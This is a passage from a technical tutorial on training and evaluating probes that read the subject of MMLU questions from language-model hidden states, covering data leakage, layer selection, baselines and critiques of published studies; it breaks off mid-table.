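The operator can keep near-duplicates as long as each group of them stays within one part of the split. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, kept all the examples from one question together when they trained probes to identify the mathematical concept behind a word problem. They had 15,384 examples from 3,846 questions, each paired with four wrong answers and given the same concept label every time. If they had assigned examples at random with 80 percent for training, a test example would have had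 a 99 percent chance of sharing its question with at least one training example.

On a second dataset they went further and held out whole topics. You can't hold out whole subjects when training a subject classifier, because it needs examples of every subject, but you can hold out whole exams or textbooks.

### Scaling and fitting

The coordinates of a hidden state can differ greatly in size, so the operator first standardises them:

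x̃ⱼ = (xⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

Here mⱼ and sⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate j over the training questions. The same formula, with the same mⱼ and sⱼ, applies to the validation and test vectors. Without this step, a coordinate with small values would need a large weight to have much influence, which the penalty described below would discourage.

Computing the means and standard deviations from all 14,042 questions would leak information from the test set into training. This usually does little harm, because these statistics don't depend on the labels. Using all the questions to choose, say, the 200 coordinates that best separate the subjects is much worse, because the probe then depends on the test labels.

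An optional next step is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces each vector's 4,096 coordinates with coordinates along the smaller number of directions in which the training vectors vary most. With 256 directions, the probe would have 57 × 256 + 57 = 14,649 parameters. The directions with the most variation aren't always the ones that separate subjects. Keeping too few also discards useful information, since the average vectors of 57 subjects can differ along as many as 56 directions.

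The operator then fits the probe by minimising

−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + (λ/2) ‖W‖²

The first term is the cross-entropy over the N training questions. The second is the regularisation penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by half the penalty strength λ. With only about 148 training questions per subject and 4,096 dimensions, the optimiser may be able to separate the training questions by subject perfectly. Without a penalty, it could then keep lowering the cross-entropy by making the weights larger, and the probe would give probabilities close to 100 percent even when it was wrong about a new question.

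The right λ depends on the data, so the operator tries several values. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tried 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and kept the value that did best on validation data, choosing the stronger penalty in a tie. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the operator sets C, the inverse of the penalty, and the library adds up the losses instead of averaging them. C = 1 therefore restrains a probe trained on 8,000 questions much less than one trained on 400.

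### Choosing the layer

The operator trains a probe for each combination of five layers and five penalty strengths, 25 in all, and picks the one with the best validation accuracy. Suppose it gets 85.6 percent on the validation part and 85.0 percent on the test part. The operator reports 85.0 percent, because 85.6 is the best of 25 scores and so is probably a little too high.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) shows this effect across 12 language models. After a layer was chosen for each model, nine of the 12 probes did worse on test data than on validation data, and the average gap between the two scores was 4.3 percent.

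A more serious mistake is to pick the layer by its test score, because that leaves no unused test data to correct the result. If five layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest of the five test scores would exceed the true accuracy by about 1.16 standard errors on average. At 85 percent accuracy, that is 0.8 points with 2,808 test questions and 2.9 points with 200. In practice the inflation is smaller, because the classifiers for different layers are tested on the same questions and tend to misclassify the same ones.

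Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) studied models that analyse electrical recordings of the brain in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*. Choosing the layer on test data rather than validation data raised the score by 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. Some of this increase may not be due to luck, because in several datasets the validation and test recordings came from different people, and the best layer may really have differed between the groups.

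The effect was smaller in language models. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict properties of words, such as their last letter, in 16 models. Choosing the best of 12 layers on the scored data raised measured accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The inflation is probably also at the low end for a subject classifier with thousands of test questions. But avoiding it has no downside, and the methods being compared often differ by only one or two points.

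### Cross-validation without leakage

Setting aside a fifth of the data for testing works well with 14,042 questions but badly with a few hundred. Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. It divides the questions into, for example, five folds, trains on four, tests on the remaining one, and repeats until each fold has been the test set once.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to small language models and trained probes on the last token's state, taken before the model had written anything. One probe predicted whether the model was about to decline to answer or confabulate (confidently give a wrong answer).

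In each round, the software used only the four training folds to standardise the vectors, reduce them to 16 directions with PCA and fit a logistic regression. It then applied all three steps unchanged to the fifth fold. A common mistake is to scale and reduce the whole dataset first and cross-validate only the classifier. Bundling the steps into a pipeline object, as Kazei did in scikit-learn, prevents this.

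PCA mattered more here than it would with MMLU. With all 784 questions, each round trains on about 627. A probe on Qwen3-1.7B's raw states would have 2,049 parameters, but PCA reduces that to 17. Kazei also tried keeping between 4 and 64 directions, and the best accuracy for each task varied by no more than five points.

One leak remained, because Kazei chose the best layer using the same folds that supplied its score. To measure the effect, Kazei shuffled the labels so that there was nothing to learn and repeated the search. The best layer still beat a classifier trained on the question's text by 0.6 points on average, and by 1.3 points or more in one run out of 20. An advantage of about one point in that study is therefore not evidence that activations classify better than text.

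Acharya and colleagues closed this gap by choosing the layer for each test fold using only the other folds. They also restarted the optimiser from scratch for each fold. Starting from the previous round's weights is faster, but those weights were trained on questions that are now in the test fold, and those questions can still influence the classifier if the optimiser stops early.

### What 85 percent means

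A subject classifier must at least beat the strategy of always answering "professional law", which would be right 10.9 percent of the time. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) counts 1,534 professional law questions among the 14,042. Guessing uniformly among the 57 subjects would be right 1.75 percent of the time. A classifier that sees only the question's text is a much harder baseline to beat.

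The share of the largest class matters even more when there are few classes. Kavuri and colleagues also trained probes to tell correct answer options from incorrect ones. The probe on Gemma-2-2B was right 74.7 percent of the time, but 75 percent of the options were incorrect, so always answering "incorrect" would have scored slightly higher.

The 85 percent is also only an estimate, since a different sample of questions would give a slightly different figure. If the test questions are independent, the 95 percent interval is approximately

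0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 2,808) = 0.85 ± 0.013

or 83.7 to 86.3 percent. Groups of similar questions make the real uncertainty larger, because ten questions about one passage tell us less than ten unrelated questions. The interval also says nothing about how the probe would do on questions from other sources.

The scores for individual subjects are much less certain. College biology has 144 questions, with about 29 in the test set. If the probe identifies 59 percent of those, the confidence interval is about 18 points either way.

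### Subjects that overlap

An overall accuracy can hide failures on small subjects, since professional law counts for as much as 15 of the smallest subjects together. Macro-averaged F1 gives every subject equal weight. For one subject,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of questions the probe correctly assigned to the subject, FP the number it wrongly assigned to it, and FN the number it missed. Macro-F1 is the average over all 57 subjects. A classifier that always answers "professional law" has an F1 of 0.20 on law and zero on everything else, so its macro-F1 is 0.003, despite its accuracy of 10.9 percent.

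A confusion matrix shows which subjects the probe mixes up. Each row is a true subject and each column a predicted one. Here is an illustrative part of one, with the other 55 subjects combined:

| True subject | Predicted college biology | Predicted high-school biology | Predicted another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 17 | 10 | 2 |
| High-school biology | 9 | 50 | 3 |
| Another subject | 1 | 4 | 2,712 |

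College biology has an F1 of 34 / (34 + 10 + 12) = 0.61, and high-school biology has 0.79. But the classifier assigned 19 of the 24 misclassified biology questions to the other biology class. Merging the two classes would give an F1 of 0.95.

Errors like these occur because Hendrycks and colleagues included some fields in MMLU at more than one level. High-school psychology, for example, has questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, while professional psychology draws on practice questions for a licensing exam. Someone who only wants to know the field can add the two probabilities or merge the classes before training. The classes to merge should be chosen using the validation part, because choosing them from the probe's errors on the test part would inflate the test score.

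Some questions belong to two subjects, such as one about a surgeon's liability for a botched operation. MMLU gives each question only one label, so the probe is marked wrong if it chooses the other subject. Fitting a separate yes-or-no classifier for each subject allows both answers, but the training data would need both labels.

The probe also learns how common each subject is in its training data. If law made up 11 percent of the training questions but only 1 percent of a service's questions, the probe would predict law too often. To correct this, the operator can multiply each subject's probability by its share of the service's questions divided by its share of the training questions, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

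### Linear and nonlinear probes

A small neural network, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer, can learn boundaries that a weighted sum cannot. With 128 hidden units, an MLP for the 57 subjects would have 531,769 parameters, a little over twice as many as the linear probe.

Kavuri and colleagues compared linear probes with MLPs on hidden states from six language models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their first task was to predict which of 23 misconceptions lay behind a wrong answer to a maths question. They tested each model on prompts with and without the wrong answer, which gave 12 comparisons. The MLP did better in only one of them, by 0.012 macro-F1, and was up to 0.024 worse in the others. These differences are small compared with the variation between folds, whose standard deviation reached 0.09, so the result doesn't establish that linear probes are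 better. With 565 examples, the MLP may have had too little data.

Their concept-labelling task, which is closer to subject classification and had 27 times as many examples, gave a different result. The MLP outscored the linear probes in all 12 comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.032 macro-F1. The linear probes scored between 0.73 and 0.80, so a weighted sum of the activations achieved most of the MLP's performance.

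MLPs can also do much worse than linear probes. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted, before a model began to answer, whether it would solve a problem. For GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, replacing a linear probe with an MLP raised AUROC on maths problems from 0.64 to 0.76, but lowered the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates from 0.40 to 0.11. For one smaller model on programming problems, the same change lowered AUROC from 0.91 to 0.56.

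A linear probe is therefore a sensible starting point, with an MLP adopted only if it clearly does better on the validation part. Both probes classify the same questions, so the comparison depends on the questions where only one of them is right. If the MLP alone is right on 85 of the 2,808 questions and the linear probe alone on 65, the MLP leads by 20 questions, or 0.7 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √150 / 2,808, or 0.9 points, so the lead is too small to justify choosing the MLP.

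More labelled data may help more than a more complex probe. An easy way to check is to train on half the data and compare the results. *Inside-Out* (2025) trained probes to recognise correct answers to factual questions and found that 1,000 training questions worked almost as well as 2,000.

### Questions outside every subject

If a user asks for a wedding poem, the probe will still choose one of the 57 subjects, because the softmax always produces probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities compare the subjects with one another and don't measure whether any of them fits. The chosen subject's probability may even be high, because a hidden state far from the training data can produce large scores. If there were only two subjects, for example, doubling their scores from 2 and 0 to 4 and 0 would raise the first one's probability from 88 to 98 percent.

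The simplest way to let the probe abstain is to require a minimum probability. Suppose that with a threshold of 70 percent, chosen on the validation part, the probe classifies 2,400 of the 2,808 test questions and gets 2,208 right. It classifies 85 percent of the questions, with 92 percent accuracy on those. Both figures are necessary because a probe can reach almost any accuracy by classifying only the easiest questions. The threshold works well for questions that fall between two subjects, but it doesn't reject a poem that happens to get a high probability.

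Measuring distance catches more of the questions that fit none of the 57 subjects. The operator computes the average training vector for each subject, usually after PCA, and rejects any question that is too far from all of them. A cutoff that accepts 99 percent of validation questions will wrongly reject about 1 percent of ordinary exam questions. Another option is to train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each subject, so that all 57 can reject a question, but these classifiers can also be overconfident about unfamiliar vectors.

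The operator could instead add a 58th class, "other", and train it on poems, recipes, small talk and whatever else users send. This works best on the kinds of text included in the training examples. MMLU's "miscellaneous" subject isn't a substitute, because its questions are exam-style too.

Whichever method the operator chooses, MMLU alone isn't enough to test it, because every MMLU question belongs to one of the 57 subjects. The operator can partly test the method by leaving a subject such as virology out of training and counting how often the probe abstains on questions about it. Virology resembles several medical subjects, so rejecting these questions is probably harder than rejecting a poem. The operator also needs a sample of real requests, because the probe's confidence and accuracy can change when questions come from a different source. Kazei trained a probe on one set of factual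 questions to predict whether Gemma 2 2B would answer correctly, then applied it to another set. The probe's predictions on the second set were right 38 percent of the time, while always predicting the more common label would have been right 80 percent of the time.

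## What experiments on question subject have found

The 85 percent accuracy in the previous section was only an illustration. Researchers have studied how language models' hidden states differ between subjects, but few have trained a probe on subject labels and reported its accuracy. One of the two main studies measured how large the hidden states are, and the other looked at which questions have similar states.

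### Four domains in four small models

In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked whether models distinguish questions from different fields during prefill, before they write anything. They used four generative models: Gemma-2B (18 layers), Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters, 32 layers), Llama2-7B (32 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers). For comparison, they added DeBERTa, an encoder, which reads text in both directions and doesn't generate any.

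They picked 30 of MMLU's 57 subjects at random and merged them into four domains, following MMLU's own broader categories. This gave 7,358 questions, of which 1,064 were maths, 2,528 biomedical, 1,763 law and 2,003 humanities. Four domains are much easier to tell apart than 57 subjects, since the classifier doesn't have to separate college biology from high-school biology. Always answering "biomedical" would be right 34 percent of the time. The domains are also rather loose, since biomedical includes two chemistry subjects and humanities includes formal logic, which looks a lot like maths.

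The team saved the last token's state at every layer for 5,000 of these questions and for 5,000 texts from other datasets. Those were GSM8K (school maths word problems), MEDMCQA (medical exam questions), CaseHOLD (excerpts from US court opinions) and articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They then summarised each state, a vector of d numbers a₁ to a_d, by its mean and its standard deviation:

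μ = (1/d) Σ aⱼ

σ = √( (1/d) Σ (aⱼ − μ)² )

Plotting σ against the layer number gives one line per question. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues call these lines "latent domain-related trajectories". They left the mean out of most of their analysis because it was less stable from one model to another.

In the generative models, lines from the same domain tended to run close together, and they still did after the team added the other datasets. DeBERTa's lines showed no clear pattern. Even in the generative models, the domains overlapped considerably. In Llama2-7B, all the domains except law fell within similar ranges, and in Phi-3-mini, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, maths overlapped with biomedical. The team attributes this to maths and medicine both relying on structured, logical reasoning. That may be right, but a similar σ is weak evidence that a model processes two questions in a similar way.

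### What one number per layer discards

A hidden state in Phi-3-mini has 3,072 numbers, and σ reduces them to one. Suppose a model's states had only four numbers, and a law question produced (2, −2, 0, 0) while a medical question produced (0, 0, 2, −2). Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √2, so their lines would coincide. A linear probe that subtracts the third number from the first would separate them, because it would give 2 for the law question and −2 for the medical question.

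The standard deviation mostly measures the vector's length, because

‖h‖² = d (σ² + μ²)

and when the mean is close to zero, σ is just the length divided by √d. The plots therefore show how large the hidden states are at each layer and not which way they point, whereas a linear probe depends mainly on direction.

So overlapping lines are no evidence that a probe would confuse two domains. Separate lines do show that the groups differ in some way, but the difference could come from anything that changes the size of the last token's state, including the dataset's format or the length of its texts. As we saw earlier, a sentence's length could be predicted from the size of its averaged word vector alone.

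### Stability across prompts and fine-tuning

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues tested whether the lines depend on how a prompt is written. They collected 12 data sources in three domains, with 16,711 medical texts, 12,383 maths texts and 11,712 legal texts. The prompts ranged from multiple-choice to open questions, and some included no instructions. In Phi-3-mini, the lines varied with the source up to about layer 16, especially in law, and then stabilised. In Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, the lines also had similar shapes across prompts. The team concluded that the deeper layers represent the domain in a way that barely depends on prompt style.

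This claim goes further than the experiment supports, because each dataset had its own template, so the questions and the style changed together. A cleaner test would put the same question into several templates. Stability within a domain also means little unless the values differ between domains, since a measure that gave every text the same value would be perfectly stable. The evidence is a set of plotted lines, with no number for how much of the variation is between domains and how much is within them.

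The team also compared the original models with publicly available fine-tuned versions, such as Phi-3-mini trained further on maths or medical text. The lines mostly stayed separate, although they overlapped more in the medical version of Llama2. The medical and emotional versions of Phi-3-mini produced lines that looked like scaled copies of the original ones. These results don't show that an old probe will work on a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change the directions a probe depends on without changing σ.

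### The routing result

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the domain, but they evaluated it on routing, the task of choosing which of several models should answer a query. They tested versions of Phi-3-mini on MMLU questions and assigned one to each domain. Maths questions went to a version fine-tuned on maths, biomedical questions to a medical version, and law and humanities questions to the original model.

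The classifier was a small neural network trained on hidden states from 4,000 MMLU questions. The paper calls the inputs "raw hidden state traces", which could mean whole vectors or one number per layer. Each test question went to the model assigned to its predicted domain, and the score was the share of questions answered correctly.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | MEDMCQA | USMLE | CaseHOLD | Average |
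|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned domain model | 0.683 | 0.400 | 0.057 | 0.258 | 0.228 | 0.487 | 0.352 |
| Classifier on Phi-3-mini's hidden states | 0.665 | 0.560 | 0.144 | 0.270 | 0.241 | 0.492 | 0.395 |
| DeBERTa fine-tuned on the text | 0.668 | 0.395 | 0.060 | 0.261 | 0.228 | 0.487 | 0.350 |
| Similarity to example questions | 0.658 | 0.374 | 0.064 | 0.248 | 0.255 | 0.480 | 0.347 |
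| Classifier on DeBERTa's hidden states | 0.630 | 0.183 | 0.086 | 0.243 | 0.255 | 0.480 | 0.313 |
| Phi-3-mini classifying after prefill and generation | 0.648 | 0.118 | 0.071 | 0.257 | 0.232 | 0.480 | 0.302 |

MATH contains harder maths problems, and USMLE questions for the US medical licensing exam. The paper reports an average of 0.336 for the similarity method, but the method's six scores average 0.347, which is the figure in the table.

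The main result is a rise in the average across six datasets from 0.352 to 0.395. The paper describes this gain of 4.3 percentage points as a 12.3 percent improvement. Almost all of it comes from the two maths datasets, GSM8K and MATH, which account for 0.247 of the 0.259 total change across the six. The average on the other four datasets rises from 0.414 to 0.417.

These gains must have come from labelling some maths questions as other subjects, not from recognising maths better. Every GSM8K question is a maths question, so a perfect domain classifier would send them all to the maths model and score 0.400, or 40 right in every 100. To get 56 right, the router must have sent at least 16 in every 100 to another model, and probably more, since sending some questions elsewhere will have made no difference. The same reasoning gives at least 9 in 100 for MATH.

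The classifier could easily have put some GSM8K problems under a subject other than maths. One asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes, which doesn't look much like MMLU's abstract algebra. If the classifier put it under humanities, the original Phi-3-mini would answer it. The maths version was chosen for its performance on multiple-choice questions, while GSM8K requires worked solutions, and the original model may simply be better at those. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models may have overfitted to their training data. Sending every question to the original Phi-3-mini would have tested whether it does better on GSM8K, but the table doesn't include that result.

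Misrouting can also lower the score. The classifier on DeBERTa's hidden states scored 0.183 on GSM8K, so it must have sent at least 21 or 22 of every 100 questions to a different model, presumably one that was worse at them. Whether an error helps or hurts depends on which model receives the question.

The scores of DeBERTa fine-tuned on the text most resemble those of an accurate domain classifier. Outside MMLU, they are all within half a percentage point of the assigned model's. Errors that cancel out could produce the same pattern, and confusing law with humanities would not affect the scores, because both go to the same model. Still, nothing in the table suggests that hidden states identify the domain better than the text does. On MMLU, the dataset both classifiers were trained on, they are practically tied at 0.665 and 0.668, below the assigned models.

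The medical results are even less informative, because the choice of model hardly matters when none of them does much better than guessing. MEDMCQA has four options, so guessing would score about 0.25, and every method scored between 0.243 and 0.270.

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how often the classifier predicted the right domain. The classifier may well have been accurate, but the published results don't show that.

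### Clusters that follow subject and then answer

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) kept the direction of the hidden states and covered all 57 MMLU subjects. They took up to 200 test questions from each subject, 9,181 in all, and saved the last token's hidden state at every layer of six models: Llama2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Mistral-7B.

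They didn't train a probe. Instead, they looked for clusters, meaning groups of questions with similar states, and checked afterwards whether each cluster matched a subject. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby states vary. It came out between 4 and 22 here, although the vectors have thousands of coordinates.
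2. Estimate how crowded the space is around each question, using the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour.
3. Treat each question that is in a more crowded spot than its neighbours as a peak, and attach every other question to a peak by moving step by step to the nearest question in a more crowded spot.
4. Merge two peaks if the dip in density between them is small enough to be due to chance.

The number of clusters comes out of the data. To compare the clusters with the subjects, Doimo and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which considers every pair of questions and checks whether the two groupings agree on keeping the pair together or apart. With 57 subjects of equal size, two random groupings would already agree on about 97 percent of pairs, because nearly all pairs are apart in both. The adjustment subtracts this chance agreement:

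ARI = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Random clusters get about 0, and clusters that match the subjects exactly get 1.

When the prompt contained five solved examples, the ARI peaked at 0.82 in Llama3-8B, 0.72 in Llama3-70B and 0.63 in Mistral-7B, though the appendix gives lower figures for Llama3-70B (0.65) and Mistral-7B (0.53). The peaks came early, at about layer 4 of 32 in Llama3-8B and layer 7 of 80 in Llama3-70B. In 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4 of Llama3-8B, more than 80 percent of the questions came from a single subject. Clusters for related subjects were close together, with medicine near biology and machine learning near computer science.

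When the prompt contained only the question, the match was much weaker, with an ARI below 0.27. The solved examples, from MMLU's development set, probably explain much of the difference, because the last token's state also reflects their subject. The lower figure is the relevant one for classifying single questions from users.

The single-question result also depends on how readily the algorithm merges clusters. In Llama3-8B, the ARI fell from 0.28 with no merging to 0.15 at the usual setting and 0.02 at a strict one, where a single cluster covered 47 subjects. The five-example results stayed between 0.72 and 0.82 across the same settings.

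A subject probe could still succeed when the ARI is low. If 56 equally large subjects formed 28 clusters of two related subjects each, such as college and high-school chemistry, the ARI would be only about 0.66, even though every question was grouped sensibly. A probe also learns from labels, so it can separate subjects that share a cluster.

In Llama3-8B, the number of clusters drops from as many as 70 to between 10 and 20 after layer 16, around the middle of the network, and the clusters match the questions' subjects less closely. The model has to predict one of four answer letters from the last token's final state, and in some models the clusters in late layers match those letters instead of the subjects.

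Fine-tuning affects how clearly a model's later layers group questions by answer letter. Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned each model on between 1,065 and 1,439 MMLU questions, after which most models were about as accurate as they were when given five solved examples. Llama3-8B, for instance, answered 64.8 percent correctly after fine-tuning and 65.1 percent with examples. The fine-tuned model's later layers formed a few large clusters in which more than 90 percent of the questions shared the same answer letter. The clusters matched the answer letters most closely in Llama3-70B, where the ARI reached about 0.45, compared with 0.25 for Llama3-8B and 0.2 for Mistral-7B.

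With solved examples instead of fine-tuning, the score for how well late clusters matched the answer letter stayed below 0.05 in Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and those clusters didn't match the subject very well either. In Llama3-70B, the score was 0.35 to 0.40. The summary "early layers encode subject, late layers encode the answer" therefore describes the largest Llama3 model fairly well, but it doesn't describe the smaller models well unless they have been fine-tuned.

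Fine-tuning mostly changed the later layers and did little to strengthen the subject clusters in the early ones. Solved examples strengthened those early clusters and changed the later layers less, even though the two methods led to similar accuracy. Anyone reusing saved activations therefore needs to know how the model was prepared for its primary task.

### Where in the network subject appears

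Hipolito Garcia and colleagues found that the lines for each domain stabilize from the middle of the network onwards, while Doimo and colleagues found that subject clusters are clearest near the start and fade after the middle. These results concern different properties of the hidden states, so they don't contradict each other.

Doimo and colleagues took their vectors just after the normalisation step that begins each layer. This step rescales every state to a standard size, which removes most of what σ measures. The lines therefore show the size of the states, while the clusters show how the states are arranged after most of the differences in size are removed. The studies also used different texts and different labels (four domains in one, 57 subjects in the other).

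Neither result shows which layers a probe would work best on, because clusters reflect whichever differences are largest. For example, late-layer states might have one coordinate that is 1 for law and −1 for medicine, and another that is 5 for answer A and −5 for answer B. Law and medical questions with the same answer would be 2 apart, and two law questions with different answers would be 10 apart, so the clusters would follow the answer. A linear probe that reads only the first coordinate would still get every subject right. Subject may therefore remain easy to decode in the late layers, long after the clusters have stopped following it.

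Hipolito Garcia and colleagues also tested depth by giving their router only the first few layers and then adding more. The router began to beat the fine-tuned models at layer 26 and did best with all 32. But the score was again the share of correct answers, and the router can beat the maths model on GSM8K only by misclassifying some questions, so layer 26 isn't the depth at which the domain becomes decodable.

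The best layer probably depends on how clearly a question's wording indicates its subject. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) trained a probe to identify which source a search query refers to, and found that the first layers did better than the middle ones. It attributes this to the source's name appearing in the query. A law question that mentions plaintiffs and damages may be almost as easy to identify in the first few layers, while one that describes a quarrel between neighbours without legal terms may need the later ones.

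Depth is also easier to compare if researchers report more than the single best layer, because accuracy often changes little across many layers. Kavuri and colleagues, whose probes identified the concept behind a maths problem, recorded the first layer at which the probe reached 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent of its best score above chance. If chance were 0.05 and the best macro-F1 were 0.80, the 90 percent mark would be 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.725. A probe might pass that mark at layer 10 and score only slightly higher at its peak in layer 22, in which case layer 10 is more informative.

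Someone planning a subject probe should save activations from a few layers in the first half of the network as well as the upper half. The operator in the previous section saved only upper layers, and would have missed the layers where Doimo and colleagues found the clearest subject structure.

### Probes trained on subject labels

At least two studies have trained probes directly on MMLU's subject labels. Both aimed to improve sparse autoencoders, the feature-finding networks mentioned earlier. Ordinary sparse autoencoders treat each token separately, and many of their features respond to particular words or punctuation. A subject usually lasts for a whole passage, so both studies encouraged some features to stay active across tokens.

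In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) added a term to a sparse autoencoder's training objective that rewards a fifth of the features for being similar on neighbouring tokens and different between unrelated texts. The autoencoder's training used no subject labels. They then trained probes on the last 20 tokens of MMLU questions to predict each question's subject, such as "High School European History". The probes used between 1 and 20 features, all the features, or the raw activations.

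Probes on the new features identified the subject considerably better than probes on the features of ordinary sparse autoencoders did. In a test with five features on Pythia-160M, a very small model, replacing the new term with a simpler one lowered accuracy at identifying the subject by 0.07. The remaining features, which had no such constraint, mostly grouped tokens by part of speech.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide how long each feature should last. Feature j has a running state that combines its previous value with its activation a on the current token:

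hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

A feature with λ = 0 responds only to the current token. With λ = 0.99, an activation still has half its effect 69 tokens later. Most features ended up fast, and a few ended up slow.

Luo and colleagues joined pieces of MMLU questions from different subjects into longer texts and trained a linear probe to predict the subject at each token. They used different source questions for training and testing. Choosing the features that changed most slowly across the text worked nearly as well as choosing them using the subject labels. Random or fastest-changing features retained much less subject information when the probe could use only a small share of them.

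The slow features were also more likely than the fast ones to activate on punctuation and conjunctions, while the fast ones activated more often on nouns. This fits the earlier advice to read the hidden state at a colon or a blank line.

Activations can also reflect a subject after the text has moved on to another. Bhalla and colleagues ran a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a maths question through the model as one text, and some features stayed active in later, unrelated parts. A probe might therefore keep classifying a conversation as law for a while after it has turned to cooking.

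Both studies also include plots in which tokens from questions on the same subject form groups. These plots are less convincing than the probes because each question contributes 20 tokens. A method that makes neighbouring tokens similar will place those 20 close together whatever the subject, so a tight group may contain tokens from only one question.

These two studies are good evidence that a linear probe can recover a question's subject from a middle layer of a small model. They are much less useful for predicting how accurate a subject classifier would be. The main experiments in both studies used only layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so they can't show how accuracy changes with depth. The main results are charts that compare types of feature but don't include a classifier that sees only the words.

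The best figure for a related property is still the 88.5 percent that *Deep de Finetti* reports for Wikipedia topics, but those labels came from word counts, not from people sorting exam questions by field.

Studies of related properties have covered more layers and larger models. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trained probes for single concepts, such as "democracy" and "investigation", at different layers of models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It also trained probes with random labels and with random vectors in place of the activations, to show how high a probe can score when there is nothing real to learn. No study discussed here has run these controls for MMLU's subjects. For models above 9 billion parameters, the only evidence on question subject is Doimo and colleagues' clusters.

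The more important gap is the lack of a comparison with classifiers that see only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) made that comparison for another property, the capabilities an assistant would need to handle a query, labelled along three axes. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B got all three labels right for 94.0 percent of 920 test queries. The best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of words or characters, did so for 86.0 percent. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60.5 percent and the best text-only classifier's to 38.6 percent.

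An eight-point advantage would also be useful for classifying subject, but the advantage there would probably be smaller. Words such as "trespassers" and "damages" are enough to identify a question as being about law, while the capabilities a query needs often depend on what the user wants done.

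## Telling subject apart from dataset, format and vocabulary

A probe can label every test question correctly without detecting the property it was meant to detect. Sahoo and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive reasoning (applying a rule), inductive reasoning (generalising from observations) and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100 percent accurate in cross-validation.

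However, each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, so a probe could get every label right just by identifying the dataset. The 250 deductive questions came from LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic problems with a passage and four options. The 250 inductive ones were four-option science questions from ARC-Challenge, and the 250 abductive ones came from αNLI, which offers two possible explanations for a pair of observations.

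A second probe, trained to predict the dataset, also reached 100 percent. This was almost inevitable, because the 250 questions labeled "deductive" are the same 250 labeled "LogiQA".

### Removing the source also removes the label

Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of format by residualisation, which subtracts from each hidden state whatever a set of unwanted features can predict. Their features f were the question's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They used ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict the hidden state h from these features, and kept the remainder:

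r = h − ĥ(f)

A probe trained on the remainders was right about 33.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. The paper concluded that the original separation was "entirely driven by format confounds". A confound is a feature that varies with the label, so a probe can score well by detecting it instead of the property being tested.

But this procedure would have brought the probe down to chance whatever the model represented. If the regression's inputs include each question's source, its prediction is roughly the average hidden state for that dataset, adjusted for response length. Subtracting that prediction leaves three groups of vectors that each average about zero. When the classes are equally common, setting every weight to zero minimizes a logistic regression's cross-entropy on such vectors, so the probe performs at chance. Suppose one coordinate of Qwen3-14B's hidden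 state were 1 for deduction and −1 for other reasoning. Every LogiQA question would have a 1 there, so the LogiQA average would be 1 and the subtraction would leave 0.

The fall to 33.5 percent therefore shows that these 750 questions can't separate reasoning mode from source, not that format explains everything. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the source may remove genuine signal, and suggest that future work regress out only option count and response length. They also found that the model's written reasoning matched the intended mode only 42.5 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent by chance. This makes it less likely that the model has three distinct ways of reasoning, but it doesn't establish what the probe detected.

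The paper understates how well the number of answer options alone predicts the mode. It reports 33.3 percent accuracy for a classifier given only that number, but such a classifier should get 67 percent. It can label all 250 two-option questions correctly and, by choosing one mode for all 500 four-option questions, get 250 of those right too. When Sahoo and colleagues kept only the four-option questions, the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, so there were other cues, such as LogiQA's passages.

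Subject labels can have the same problem. The extra datasets that Hipolito Garcia and colleagues plotted include GSM8K, which contains only maths, and CaseHOLD, which contains only law. MMLU's professional medicine questions, all written for one exam, are a milder case.

### What each control rules out

Researchers use several controls to narrow down what a probe relies on, and each rules out a different explanation for a high score.

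| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
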